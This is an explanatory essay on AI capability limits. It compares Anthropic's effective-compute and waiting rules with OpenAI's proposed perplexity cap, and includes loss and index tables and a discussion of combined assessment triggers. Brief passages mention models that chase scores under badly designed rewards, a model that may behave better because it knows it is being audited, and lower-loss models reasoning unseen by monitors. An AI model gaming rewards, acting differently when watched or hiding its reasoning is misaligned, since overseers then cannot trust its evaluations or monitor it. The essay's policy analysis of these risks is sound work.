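Anthropic's rule compared each model with the last one assessed, which prevents the gradual drift of bio-creep. Suppose every release has 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before. No release would reach four times the effective compute of its predecessor, but the sixth release after an assessment would have 1.3⁶ = 4.8 times that of the last model assessed.

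A rule of this kind should also cover unclear results. If a full assessment is required only when the new model clearly exceeds the old one, a developer can avoid it by running a test too small to show a clear difference. It would be safer to require the assessment unless the developer can show that the increase is below the trigger.

Training compute is a simpler trigger, but it is becoming a poor one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to define a frontier model. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

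Anthropic has also adopted a waiting rule that depends on a comparison. If a new model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days after training before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that safety and security work is exempt, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

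### Perplexity as a common limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to agree on a series of limits and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest perplexity as the measure, which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

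*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is e raised to the power of the loss, which is the average of −ln(probability the model gave the right token) over all tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing evenly between two options. Developers usually report its logarithm, which is the loss. They measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which trains it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

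On a held-out part of OpenAI's own code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the logarithms are natural, the perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki associates 0.99 with fluent conversation, 0.91 with useful step-by-step reasoning, and levels below 0.8 with major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which, and proposes that developers stop at an agreed level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

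There may not be much time to agree on a perplexity limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. From there, at the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026).

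Perplexity is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, because Pachocki gives no human score to compare with the models' scores. A perplexity limit would cap the model's own level, but someone would still have to work out how it compares with human ability.

Equal drops in perplexity may also not reflect equal gains in ability. No text is fully predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knows its value. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.40, the same drop would remove only 22%.

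Comparing models from different developers is harder still, because developers use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, its total loss is 900. A model that predicts the file equally well but splits it into 900 longer tokens has an average loss of 1.00, so it looks worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Measuring loss per character would fix the tokenizer problem, but not the difference in test data.

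### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it.

The main objection to using loss is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table uses the figures reported by 机器之心.

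| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so only the trends are comparable. A loss limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A limit on capability needs an upper bound, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to provide only a lower bound.

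Loss and the index move together over several years, but less closely among models from about the same time, much as benchmark scores correlate less when only the strongest models are compared. They may also move at different speeds, since METR found that the index did not accelerate as much as the loss did in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

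Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game a limit on loss. Under a limit, they would want their models to look worse, and small changes to the end of pretraining can raise the loss without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Kaplan argues that lowering an index score would require either a worse product or a false report.

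Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic's automated audits gave lower misalignment scores to models built on stronger pretraining, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because it covers only four models, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit.

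OpenAI's opposite worry also has some support, because models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

### Whether one number can bound a difference

The index also has trouble separating models with close scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a score of 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If two models had intervals like that and their errors were independent, their scores would have to differ by about 5 points for the index to separate them. Anthropic's November model is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, which is enough. But in August, the company had an internal model at 175.8 and released Fable 5.1 at 174.6. That 1.2-point gap is too small for the index to show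 whether the internal model advanced the frontier beyond Fable 5.1, and under the 14-day rule somebody would have to decide. Models tested on the same benchmarks share some of their errors, so the index may be able to separate models that are less than 5 points apart.

Even a precise tie on the index would not mean that two models were equally good at a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. Another employer's tasks might favour Astra, but the result shows that a small difference in a general score does not mean a small difference in every kind of work. Research matters a great deal to anyone worried about AI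 speeding up its own development.

The test setup can affect a score as much as the choice of model does. On the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Fable leads by about 9 points if both models use the standard setup, but Astra leads by 21 points if we compare each model's best published score.

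Which figure to use depends on the decision. A buyer should test both models in the software the firm will use. Someone ranking models in general needs to test them all in the same setup or state another rule, such as using the best result each developer can achieve. A safety team should use the 100% figure, because it shows that the model has the ability and a determined user could build a similar setup.

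The 30-point gap also weakens Kaplan's claim that index scores are hard to lower. A developer who wanted a model to look weaker could report its results on a standard setup, without making a false statement or damaging the product. A limit based on an index would therefore have to specify how hard the developer must try to get a high score.

### Using a single measure and a profile together

A single measure takes little work to obtain and is easy to compare over time. Perplexity requires only one pass through held-out text and no marking of answers, and it is available before the riskier stages of training begin. A promise not to go below 0.70 is also much easier to check than a promise not to build anything dangerous.

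But a single measure doesn't show where the risk lies. Two new models could each gain 5 points on the index, one by translating better and the other by finding more flaws in software. A safety team would treat them very differently, and would need a profile of separate abilities to tell them apart. However, a profile covers only the abilities that somebody thought to list. Perplexity can fall noticeably before anyone has a test for the new abilities that follow, which is the best argument for using it.

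The two companies' positions are closer than their dispute suggests. Pachocki proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to monitoring and to how much of the development work AI does.

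A developer could run a full assessment whenever loss falls by a set amount, an index rises by a set amount, or a fixed number of months has passed since the last assessment. The index trigger would have caught o3, which the loss trigger alone would have missed. The loss trigger could catch a strong pretrained model before reinforcement learning had brought out its abilities. Extra triggers cause some unnecessary assessments, but missing a necessary one could do far more harm. The release decision should still depend on direct tests of the dangerous abilities.

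Developers currently produce all of these measurements, and outsiders often can't use the strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, who are independent testers with access similar to an employee's. These testers could run the tests on internal models before release.
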